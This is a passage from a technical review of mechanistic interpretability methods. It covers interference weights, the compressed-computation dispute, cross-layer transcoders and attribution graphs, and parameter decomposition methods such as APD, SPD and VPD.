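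Anthropic ran into the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many virtual weights joined latents that were never active together across millions of tokens (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Weighting each connection by how strongly its two latents were active together pushed unrelated pairs down the ranking. But if one latent always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero however important it is.

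### What counts as interference

Researchers have no ground truth for which virtual weights are real, so they need a working definition. Olah and colleagues consider two. Under the first, interference is any difference between the network's weights and those of an ideal larger network with room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The two definitions can classify the same weight differently, and both take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model.

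In a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, two training runs from different random starts produced matching real weights but unrelated interference weights. A harder toy network represented 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to approximate a more complicated circuit. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not have separated them. Olah and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and deserving low confidence.

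Olah and colleagues also question whether the weights of a compressed network are a sum of the weights of its circuits, as parameter decomposition assumes. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and a circuit for each should double its value. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but adding the two circuits' weights would give 4. They acknowledge that one could call the shared weight a single component, but this seems less natural when features overlap only partly and so share only part of their weights.

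### Interference in a trained transformer

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents plus an error term, then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They scored the weights on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how far removing a weight would shift the output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the loss, and is negative for harmful weights.

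One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model must predict "E" after "IN". On the direct path from token to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The path doesn't pass through the transcoder, so a poor dictionary can't be the cause.

Large weights aren't always misleading. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. But a latent that fires on newlines had its largest positive weights from token positions, and position information arriving through attention canceled them almost exactly.

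Overall, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight exceeded any harmful one by a factor of ten or more. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate effectiveness, so the score can't separate them there. It is still a better guide than size for deciding what to remove. Dropping the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and dropping 85% raised it by about 0.07. (The model's training loss ended at around 3.33.)

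What remained was still too much to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Some weights help more than others, and keeping about 2.4% of them would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, although this estimate ignores interactions between the weights removed. But 2.4% of 331 million weights is still more than twice the number of parameters in the original transformer.

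Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong units, and that the same model might look sparse if described in units such as languages or parts of speech. That is possible, but they haven't found such a description. The transformer was also still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

### The compressed-computation dispute

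A toy network from Braun and colleagues' 2025 paper seemed to show that training can produce computation in superposition. With only 50 neurons, it should return ReLU(*x*) + *x* for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. If the neurons computed 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignored the rest, the loss would be 1/6 for each ignored function and 0 for the others, or about 0.083 on average. The trained network had a lower loss. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and, according to *Compressed Computation*, distinguished it from computation in superposition.

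Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to the residual stream. The inputs enter and leave a 1,000-dimensional stream through a fixed random embedding *W_E*. The stream should carry *x* through unchanged, but the embedding directions overlap slightly, so it delivers *W_E*ᵀ*W_E* *x*. The MLP therefore has to produce

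ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where *M* = *I* − *W_E*ᵀ*W_E*.

The off-diagonal entries of *M* are the embedding's interference with the sign reversed. They mix other inputs into each target, so the MLP has this mixing to learn as well as the 100 ReLU functions.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer MLP on this target and reproduced the original results. On sparse inputs, the network beat a loss of 0.083 with a random *M* but not with *M* set to zero. The loss fell as they increased the typical size of *M*'s entries to about 0.03, and rose again for much larger values. To test whether *M* merely helps training find a good solution, they took a network trained with *M* and continued training it without *M*. The loss went straight back to 0.083.

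The trained weights fit this account. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by *M*. Bhagat and colleagues then built weights by factorising *M*, without training on the ReLU task. These weights also achieved a loss below 0.083 over a range of sizes for *M*, but their loss was higher than the trained network's and they were less sparse.

This is a strong case that *M* is responsible for the advantage. It is less clear how the network uses *M*, since adding *Mx* gives the MLP more to compute and yet the loss goes down. The comparison with 0.083 also isn't quite fair, because that figure assumes *M* is zero, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the equivalent for other values of *M*.

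Training without *M* did not find a better solution with 50 neurons, but this doesn't prove that none exists. In the known constructions, sharing neurons helps only when layers are wide. Evidence that training can find such solutions has to come from other networks, such as the small ones in which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found output channels. No one has yet measured how much large language models compute in superposition.

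## Attribution graphs: splitting activations into sparse parts

A sparse autoencoder breaks up the activations at one point in a network. To describe a computation, researchers also need to know how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers. Autoencoders don't provide a simple description of these effects when there is an MLP between the layers.

Suppose one autoencoder describes an MLP's input and another describes its output. An input latent usually feeds many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If *a* and *b* are the values of two input latents, the AND neuron ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) responds to *a* when *b* is 1 but not when *b* is 0. The effect of an input latent on an output latent therefore depends on which other input latents are active, so no fixed number describes it. Gradients or ablations can estimate the effect on a given input, but the estimate may not hold for other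 inputs.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders to get around this. Transcoders are wide, sparse substitutes for MLP layers. Each transcoder latent reads one direction from the MLP's input, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting number, and writes one direction to the MLP's output. No neurons are between it and the latents of the next layer. Its direct contribution to a later latent through the residual stream is its value times the virtual weight between them, whatever else is active.

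Transcoders seem to be no less accurate than autoencoders. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained transcoders and autoencoders of identical design on an image-generating model. At equal sparsity, the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs as well as the autoencoders did, or slightly better.

A transcoder falls between describing activations and describing the network's own weights. Unlike an autoencoder, which describes a single set of activations, it describes a function from one set to another. It does this with new weights, fitted to examples of the MLP's inputs and outputs, whereas parameter decomposition splits the MLP's own matrices. The difference matters because two sets of weights can agree on every training example and still compute their answers differently. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even a transcoder with zero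 training error might behave differently from the MLP on unfamiliar inputs.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the transcoder into a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers in a row strengthen the same information, a single latent can represent all of those steps.

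Let *xₗ* be the residual stream at layer *l* and *yₗ* the output of that layer's MLP. The latent values are

*aₗ* = JumpReLU(*Eₗ xₗ*)

where *Eₗ* is the encoder matrix and JumpReLU zeroes any value that doesn't exceed the latent's threshold. The reconstruction of the MLP output adds up contributions from every layer *k* up to and including *l*:

*ŷₗ* = Σₖ *Dₖₗ aₖ*

where *Dₖₗ* is the decoder matrix from layer *k* to layer *l*. The reconstruction at layer 3, for example, is *D₁₃a₁* + *D₂₃a₂* + *D₃₃a₃*.

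Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty,

Σₗ |*ŷₗ* − *yₗ*|² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(*c* |*dₗᵢ*| *aₗᵢ*)

where *aₗᵢ* is the value of latent *i* in layer *l*, and |*dₗᵢ*| is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. The constants λ and *c* set the strength and shape of the penalty. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to small inputs and then levels off at 1. It is about 0.10 at 0.1 and 0.995 at 3, so making a strongly active latent twice as strong adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active latents, whereas an L1 penalty keeps growing with their values. Multiplying by the decoder's length closes a loophole, because otherwise a latent could lower its penalty by shrinking its value and lengthening its decoder to compensate.

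Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CLTs had 300,000 to 10 million latents in total across all layers for the 18-layer model, and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. Training CLTs takes a lot of compute because they write to many layers. In a model with L layers, their decoders need about L/2 times as many parameters as ordinary transcoder decoders. For Gemma 2, the team estimated that training on one Nvidia H100 would take about 210 hours for 2 million latents on the 2-billion-parameter version, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter version.

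### From a replacement model to a local one

A replacement model keeps the original network's attention layers but substitutes the trained CLT's reconstruction for each MLP's output. A small error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. The CLT then receives activations unlike those it was trained on, so errors can build up.

Ameisen and colleagues checked how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the two matched on 50% of the test prompts. They had sampled the prompts at random from an open collection of pretraining-style text, then kept only those where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes tokens that almost any model would get right, where agreement is probably easiest, and all cases where the original was wrong, where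 agreement may be harder. The 50% therefore applies to moderately difficult predictions, and it could be too high or too low for ordinary text.

A substitute that disagrees half the time on such prompts is a shaky basis for explaining any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original network on the prompt, record its internal values, and make three changes:

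- The CLT replaces the MLPs, and an error term restores whatever it missed. If an MLP's true output is (5, 1) and the reconstruction is (4, 1.5), the error term is (1, −0.5). There is one error term for each layer and token position.
- The attention patterns stay fixed at their recorded values, so each head carries a fixed share of information from one position to another.
- The normalisation denominators also stay fixed. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer by dividing it by a measure of its own size, which would otherwise make every contribution depend on all the others.

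The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. The error terms would guarantee this match even with a useless dictionary, so it is no evidence that the latents are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may differ from it further away. The local model is simpler than the original because its only remaining nonlinear step turns each latent's input into its value.

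### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model for one prompt and one output position. It has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active latents at each position, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. An edge from source *s* to target *t* has the weight

*Aₛₜ* = *aₛ wₛₜ*

where *aₛ* is the source latent's value and *wₛₜ* is the virtual weight between the two. For a cross-layer latent, the virtual weight is

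*wₛₜ* = Σₗ *eₜ*ᵀ *Jₗₜ dₛₗ*

where *dₛₗ* is the direction the source writes at layer *l* and *eₜ* is the direction the target reads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the reason for the sum: the source can contribute to several MLP outputs, and each of them may influence the target.

The matrix *Jₗₜ* covers all the linear routes from the MLP output at layer *l* to the target's input. Some routes stay in the residual stream, where only the fixed normalisation changes the information. Others pass through one or more attention heads, each of which multiplies the information by its recorded attention weight and its value and output matrices. The virtual weight depends on the prompt's attention patterns, except for the part that runs only through the residual stream, which is the same for every prompt.

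Because every step is linear, a latent's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation, its value before the threshold. In an invented example, the residual stream has two dimensions, and the target latent reads the direction (1, 2) and has four sources. One source, latent B, is at an earlier token, and an attention head passes on half of what B writes.

| Source | What it writes | Value | Virtual weight | Edge |
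| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent A | (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Latent B | (1, −1) | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Error term | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edges sum to 6.5. Working through the stream gives the same answer. The four sources add up to

(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) + 0.5 × 2(1, −1) + (0.5, 0) = (2.5, 2)

and the dot product of (2.5, 2) with (1, 2) is 6.5. If the target's threshold is 1, it fires. Without latent A the total would be 0.5 and it would stay off, so A accounts for most of its activity on this prompt. On a prompt where A is inactive, its edge would be zero, as most interference weights are in these graphs.

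Real networks also have constant terms, such as biases, that don't come from any source. Mazur and colleagues collect these into a single number for each target, and the edges into a target sum exactly to its pre-activation minus that number.

To compute the edges, Ameisen and colleagues run one backward pass for each target node. A backward pass is the procedure used to calculate gradients in training, but here they block it at every nonlinear step. Each pass gives all the edges into its target node, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active latents.

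### Pruning

About a hundred latents are active at each token position, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Most of these edges have little effect on the output. Deciding which to keep requires considering indirect paths as well as direct edges, because an early latent may affect the output only through a chain of other latents.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore score each node by its influence along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. If *A* is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

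*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Suppose latent X supplies 60% of an output's input and latent Y supplies 40%, while an earlier latent Z supplies half of X's input and a quarter of Y's. The influence of Z on the output is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, even without a direct edge.

By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes up to 80% of the total influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The reported cost is a drop of about 20% in completeness, a score for how much of the important nodes' input comes from latents and tokens instead of errors. Pruned nodes count as errors. For an acronym prompt similar to the one below, Ameisen and colleagues report:

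| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The team chose the default by hand to balance readability and coverage, and calls it arbitrary. The scores also ignore signs, so two strong paths that cancel each other out both count as influential.

Even after pruning, the graph for a longer prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then label the latents by looking at text that activates them, and group those with similar roles into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues did the grouping by hand because no automated method they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

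### How a model writes an acronym

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model presumably works out the letters. Its vocabulary marks capitals separately, which makes "DAG" a single token, so the model has to combine three initials before it outputs anything.

The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three latents at "Digital" respond to the word in different contexts and capitalisations. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them. The latents for each word excite others that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for an answer starting with D and "say _A" for one with A as its second letter. These feed a "say DA_" group and a "say DAG"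 group, which raises the score of the final token. The groups for individual letters and their combinations appear mostly in layer 13 and above.

Attention heads carry the information from the words to the final position. Each word group also has a direct edge to the output that passes through attention heads but no later latents. Other latents signal that the text is inside an acronym, or that the acronym has already started with N. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects where the heads attend, which a graph with fixed attention patterns can't show.

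To check the graph, they reversed the activity of one group at a time in the original model. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected the "say DA_" group, as the graph predicts.

This account is much more specific than "the model copies the initials". It is also an edited summary, because the researchers chose and named the groups, and their diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts. They chose not to measure how much of the output such a diagram accounts for on its own.

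### Addition and the limits of one step

Since a latent's input is a sum of edges, there are things it cannot compute in one step. Suppose a latent should fire whenever two digits add up to 5. Each digit contributes its own edge, so the pre-activations obey

*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the latent is above its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be above it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and both of those would be mistakes. A network needs an intermediate step that responds to particular combinations of digits.

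Ameisen and colleagues found such a step in Haiku's graph for "36+59=". Some latents respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these excite latents for sums ending in 5. Separate paths estimate the size of the answer, with one group representing a sum near 92. The paths combine near the end to give 95.

### What the graph leaves blank

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. Even the largest dictionaries had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, and the error can be much larger on unusual text. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

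Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even though a latent's inactivity can determine the output. Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which latents for familiar names suppress. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" latents are off, so they don't appear in the graph. The team found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", where they stay on. This comparison works well if a researcher already suspects what might be missing. How to choose among tens of millions of inactive latents without such a suspicion is still an open problem.

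### Open tools and uses in 2026

Researchers can now build these graphs without Anthropic's internal software by using *circuit-tracer*, a library published in 2025 by Hanna, Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes it as the open reference implementation. The website Neuronpedia displays graphs for selected models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) adds a tool for comparing graphs before and after an edit to a model's factual knowledge, such as one that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The tool's public version works only with Gemma-2-2B.

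Training the dictionaries has also become easier. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library for training CLTs and used it on Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. They report a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error nodes. The graphs they scored include error terms, so these scores aren't comparable with the 50% next-token match.

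Labelling and grouping still take a lot of human work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for both and reports useful annotations, based on 15 reference graphs for one model. The grouping does not use a latent's layer, token position or edges, so it leaves out some of the evidence a person would use.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) applied the method to multilingual models to test whether they work internally in English. They trained small GPT-2-style models on different mixtures of five languages and measured how evenly each latent's activity was spread across the languages. Latents were fairly language-specific in the early layers, widely shared in the middle and more specific again towards the end. The same pattern appeared in a model trained on equal parts French, German,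 Arabic and Chinese, so sharing in the middle layers doesn't require English or any other dominant language. It may require a certain depth, since four-layer models didn't show the pattern.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a separate transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, a model that takes both images and text. Latents that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20. Earlier latents mostly responded to either images or text. This finding relies on human labels for the latents of a single model, and the team had trouble telling which part of an image some latents responded to.

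Mazur and colleagues applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns noise into an image in four steps and processes text and image in separate streams. Each graph explains one latent at one position and step, not a whole image. Across 20 such targets, the text stream's share of the attribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Earlier research had shown that diffusion models rely on the prompt mainly at the start, so this result is more a check on the graphs than a discovery about the model. In an intervention consistent with this result, suppressing the text latents for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

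## Parameter decomposition: splitting weights into sparse parts

Parameter decomposition works directly on the network's weights, without using transcoders. It treats the weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of lists of the same length, called parameter components.

Braun and colleagues set three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible, meaning it has low rank and spans few matrices. All three are needed to rule out trivial decompositions. The whole network could count as one component if components didn't have to be simple, and each weight could be its own component if the network could use any number of them at once. If the components didn't have to add up to the original weights, they could be unrelated to the network.

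Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they form a single direction in weight space. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact, while removing that part of the weights should not affect the output on any other input. This is an assumption about how networks store knowledge, and most of the evidence for it so far comes from toy networks.

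### More pieces than the rank

Parameter decomposition aims to split the 2×3 matrix that stores the three feature directions at 120 degrees into a sum of three rank-one matrices. Each one keeps one feature's column and has zeros everywhere else, so an input with one feature on needs only one of them.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find this answer. It requires the directions that the pieces read to be perpendicular to one another, and also the directions they write, so it never returns more pieces than the rank of the matrix. Here the rank is two. One valid result is a piece for each row:

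- The first piece reads (1, −1/2, −1/2) and writes (1, 0).
- The second piece reads (0, √3/2, −√3/2) and writes (0, 1).

An input with only feature 2 active needs both pieces, and neither piece belongs to a single feature. Any method for undoing superposition in the weights must therefore allow more pieces than the matrix's rank. SVD also depends only on the matrix itself, whereas parameter decomposition chooses pieces by their effect on the network's final output, after all the later nonlinear steps.

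Allowing extra components brings back the problem of infinitely many solutions, so sparse use must again be the criterion for choosing one. However, Braun and colleagues argue that a network can't implement more mechanisms than it has weights, so the components can outnumber a matrix's rank but not its entries.

### Choosing components by gradient

Braun and colleagues' own method, from January 2025, is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). At each training step, it estimates how much every component matters on every input. Testing this by removing components in every possible combination would take far too long, so APD uses gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight affects the output. It combines the gradients with a component's weights to estimate that component's contribution. APD then trains the highest-scoring components to reproduce the original output on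 their own. In some experiments, they also trained the components to match some of the original hidden activations, since the components might otherwise reach the same output by a different computation.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied, one with five features in two dimensions and one with 40 features in ten. In both, each feature's column had a component that pointed in almost exactly the same direction. But the components were too short, by about 11% in the smaller network and 7% in the larger. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty, which shrinks the components' singular values, conflicted with reconstructing the output.

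They also used the compressed-computation network, whose apparent advantage Bhagat and colleagues later traced to its residual stream. APD found a component for each of the network's 100 functions, even though the functions share 50 neurons. As a check, the researchers repeatedly removed half of the components. The error hardly rose unless they removed components for the active inputs, in which case it rose a lot. Some components also carried part of a second function, however, so removing them occasionally raised the error when it shouldn't have. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, APD found components that spanned both, but more of them covered two functions.

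APD needs too much memory to run on much larger networks. Every component is as large as the network itself, so if the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, memory grows with the square of the network's size. APD is also very sensitive to its settings, especially the number of components it keeps. The researchers fixed this number for each batch of inputs. If a batch has fewer active features than the number allows, training splits some features across several components. In a real network, nobody knows the right number in advance. APD worked on the network with five features in two dimensions only after a special adjustment to the gradients, which didn't help elsewhere.

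Gradients can understate how much a component matters. Suppose a component adds 3 to the input of a function that levels off at 1. A tiny change to that input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the component appears not to matter, even though removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, kept the gradients but made them the thing to decompose. Their method, L3D, pairs each input with the network's output on another, randomly chosen input. It measures the divergence *D* between the two outputs and computes the gradient of *D* with respect to all the weights, written ∇*D*. Training then looks for two matrices, *V*_in and *V*_out, such that

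∇*D* ≈ *V*_out Λ *V*_in ∇*D*.

Here *V*_in turns the gradient into one score per subnetwork, Λ keeps the largest scores in the batch and sets the others to zero, and *V*_out turns the remaining scores back into a gradient. This is much like a sparse autoencoder applied to gradients instead of activations. Each subnetwork is a direction in parameter space, and L3D restricts the subnetworks to low rank, so they take much less memory than APD's full-rank components.

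The choice of reference output affects which directions count as important. Chrisman and colleagues considered a uniform output, which would favour subnetworks that produce unusually high or low values, and the average output, which may not resemble any output the network gives. In early prototypes, all three choices gave reasonable results on toy models, though the researchers did not compare them rigorously.

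On five features in two dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with directions almost parallel to the true ones. The reconstructed gradients were still off by 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attributed to interference when several features are active. Shifting the weights along one subnetwork at a time mainly affected inputs with the matching feature, and a large enough shift switched off that feature's computation.

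Chrisman and colleagues point out that this toy network is an easy case because each of its weights belongs to only one feature. The same caution applies to APD's results on it. Chrisman and colleagues therefore built harder networks whose circuits share weights, and they report near-perfect recovery there too. They also report preliminary results on a real transformer and an image network.

APD divides up the weights a network uses, while L3D has the slightly different aim of identifying the changes to those weights that would matter for a given input. These changes are useful for editing a network, but nothing in L3D's loss makes its subnetworks add up to the original weights, and a subnetwork's sign is arbitrary. L3D is also limited by its reliance on gradients, which describe only small changes.

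### Testing components by removing them at random

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), replaced gradients with actual removals and dropped the fixed number of active components. They also made the pieces much smaller. SPD writes each weight matrix *W* as

*W* ≈ Σ *u_c v_c*ᵀ,

where each term is a rank-one subcomponent that belongs to one matrix only. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, a full-size piece has about 2.4 million entries. A subcomponent needs only the 3,840 numbers in its two vectors, roughly 600 times fewer.

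Each subcomponent has a causal importance *g* on each input. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent in full. A value of 0 means that any amount of it can go without changing the output. SPD tests these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore lies somewhere between *g* and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0.2 may lose up to 80% of its strength. SPD runs the network with the masked weights and trains it to match the original output.

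Removing subcomponents partially and independently matters because their effects can cancel. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same output score. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that always removed them together. But with masks of 0.9 and 0.2, their contributions become 2.7 and −0.6, and the score is off by 2.1. Avoiding such errors requires giving both a high importance.

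Measuring importance directly would take too many removals, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict it. The network takes the dot product of *v* with the activations and outputs a number *g* between 0 and 1. The reconstruction loss alone would allow these networks to always output 1, so SPD also penalizes the sum of *gᵖ*, with *p* above zero. Other losses train the subcomponents to sum to the original weights and to match the original output, both when all layers are masked and when only one layer is.

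Splitting a subcomponent into two half-strength copies doesn't lower the penalty, because the network would need both copies and each would have an importance near 1. The penalty also acts on importance and leaves the size of the weights alone, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues expected it to avoid APD's shrinkage. The results on the toy networks bear this out:

| Toy network | Method | Cosine with the true direction | Length relative to the true length |
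| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the steps that store and read the features. In the smaller network, SPD found seven subcomponents of non-negligible size, although it had 20 available for each matrix. Five stored one feature each, and the other two added up to the identity matrix. APD failed on this network.

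SPD and APD gave different results on the compressed-computation network. Both split the MLP's input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 pieces, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were all active on every input, which suggests a single piece of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because its number of active components was badly chosen, and SPD does match the original network more closely. But they also say they were unsure beforehand which answer was right. SPD's result for this matrix therefore can't count as the recovery of a known mechanism, though the paper tends to present all its toy results that way.

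SPD still requires choosing some settings, mainly the strength of the importance penalty. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents responded to the same function, and when it was too strong, the output matrix split into about one subcomponent per function, much as it had under APD, and the reconstruction got worse. The team later found that this splitting was largely a technical fault caused by letting some masks fall slightly below zero.

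SPD again found the expected subcomponents in a network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had difficulty with more than two layers. The results for these deeper networks depended on the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were also slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why.

### Searching for the worst removals

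Random removals were enough for toy networks but ran into problems on language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in May 2026, traces these problems to the difference between average and worst-case error. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each push an output score by 0.1, half up and half down, so that they cancel in the original network. Independent random masks leave a typical error of only about 0.3. Keeping every upward push and removing every downward one gives an error of 5, but random sampling will almost never produce that combination.

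The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations. It uses the same masks as SPD but adjusts the numbers *r* by gradient ascent, keeping each between 0 and 1, to make the output as wrong as possible. It then trains the decomposition to produce the right output under the resulting masks. An unlimited search would be too strict, because unused circuits in superposition always leave a little interference, and the search could line it all up in one direction. VPD is meant to penalise faults that recur over many inputs, but not noise that matters only when the masks are finely tuned for one input.

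VPD's total loss is a weighted sum of five terms,

*L* = β₁*L*_adv + β₂*L*_stoch + β₃*L*_imp + β₄*L*_freq + β₅*L*_Δ.

In the table below, *y* is the original output, *y′*(*r*) is the output with masked weights, and *D* is the KL divergence between them, averaged over the batch. *n* is the number of tokens in the batch, and *N* is the number of weights being decomposed. The sums in the importance and frequency losses run over all tokens and subcomponents.

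| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial reconstruction, *L*_adv | maximum over *r* of *D*(*y*, *y′*(*r*)) | Keep the output right under the worst removals |
| Stochastic reconstruction, *L*_stoch | *D*(*y*, *y′*(*r*)) for random *r* | Keep the output right under random removals |
| Importance minimality, *L*_imp | (1/*n*) Σ *gᵖ* | Need few subcomponents per token |
| Frequency minimality, *L*_freq | (1/*n*) Σ *gᵖ* log₂(1 + *s_c*) | Avoid subcomponents with several jobs |
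| Delta size, *L*_Δ | (1/*N*) Σ (*W* − Σ *u_c v_c*ᵀ)² | Make the subcomponents add up to the weights |

The quantity *s_c* is the sum of *gᵖ* for subcomponent *c* over the whole batch, so it measures how often the network needs that subcomponent. For the stochastic loss, VPD masks a random subset of the matrices at each token, anywhere from one to all of them. This replaces SPD's separate losses for single layers and for the whole network.

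The subcomponents never add up to the weights exactly, so VPD gives each matrix a leftover piece,

Δ = *W* − Σ *u_c v_c*ᵀ.

With Δ included, the sum is exact by definition. Δ could otherwise contain part of the computation undetected, so VPD fixes its causal importance at 0. Its mask can then take any value from 0 to 1, including values chosen by the search for bad removals. If the network relied on something in Δ, removing it would raise the reconstruction losses. But those losses are never quite zero, and Δ can have a rank well above one, so VPD also penalises the size of Δ.

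VPD predicts causal importance in a more elaborate way than SPD, using one eight-layer transformer for all the subcomponents at once. The transformer receives the inputs to every weight matrix, and it can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which the language model can't do. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model has. The transformer's size doesn't make the subcomponents wrong, since they come from the language model's own weights. But a short list of the subcomponents needed on some input doesn't show how the much larger transformer computed that list.

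### Why rank one is not simple enough

A rank-one matrix would seem to be as simple as a piece can get, but it can still hold several unrelated circuits. Suppose one circuit reads direction *a* and another reads direction *b*, and both write direction *u*. Their sum is

*u aᵀ* + *u bᵀ* = *u*(*a* + *b*)ᵀ,

which also has rank one. If the two circuits are never active together, the merged piece does both jobs correctly.

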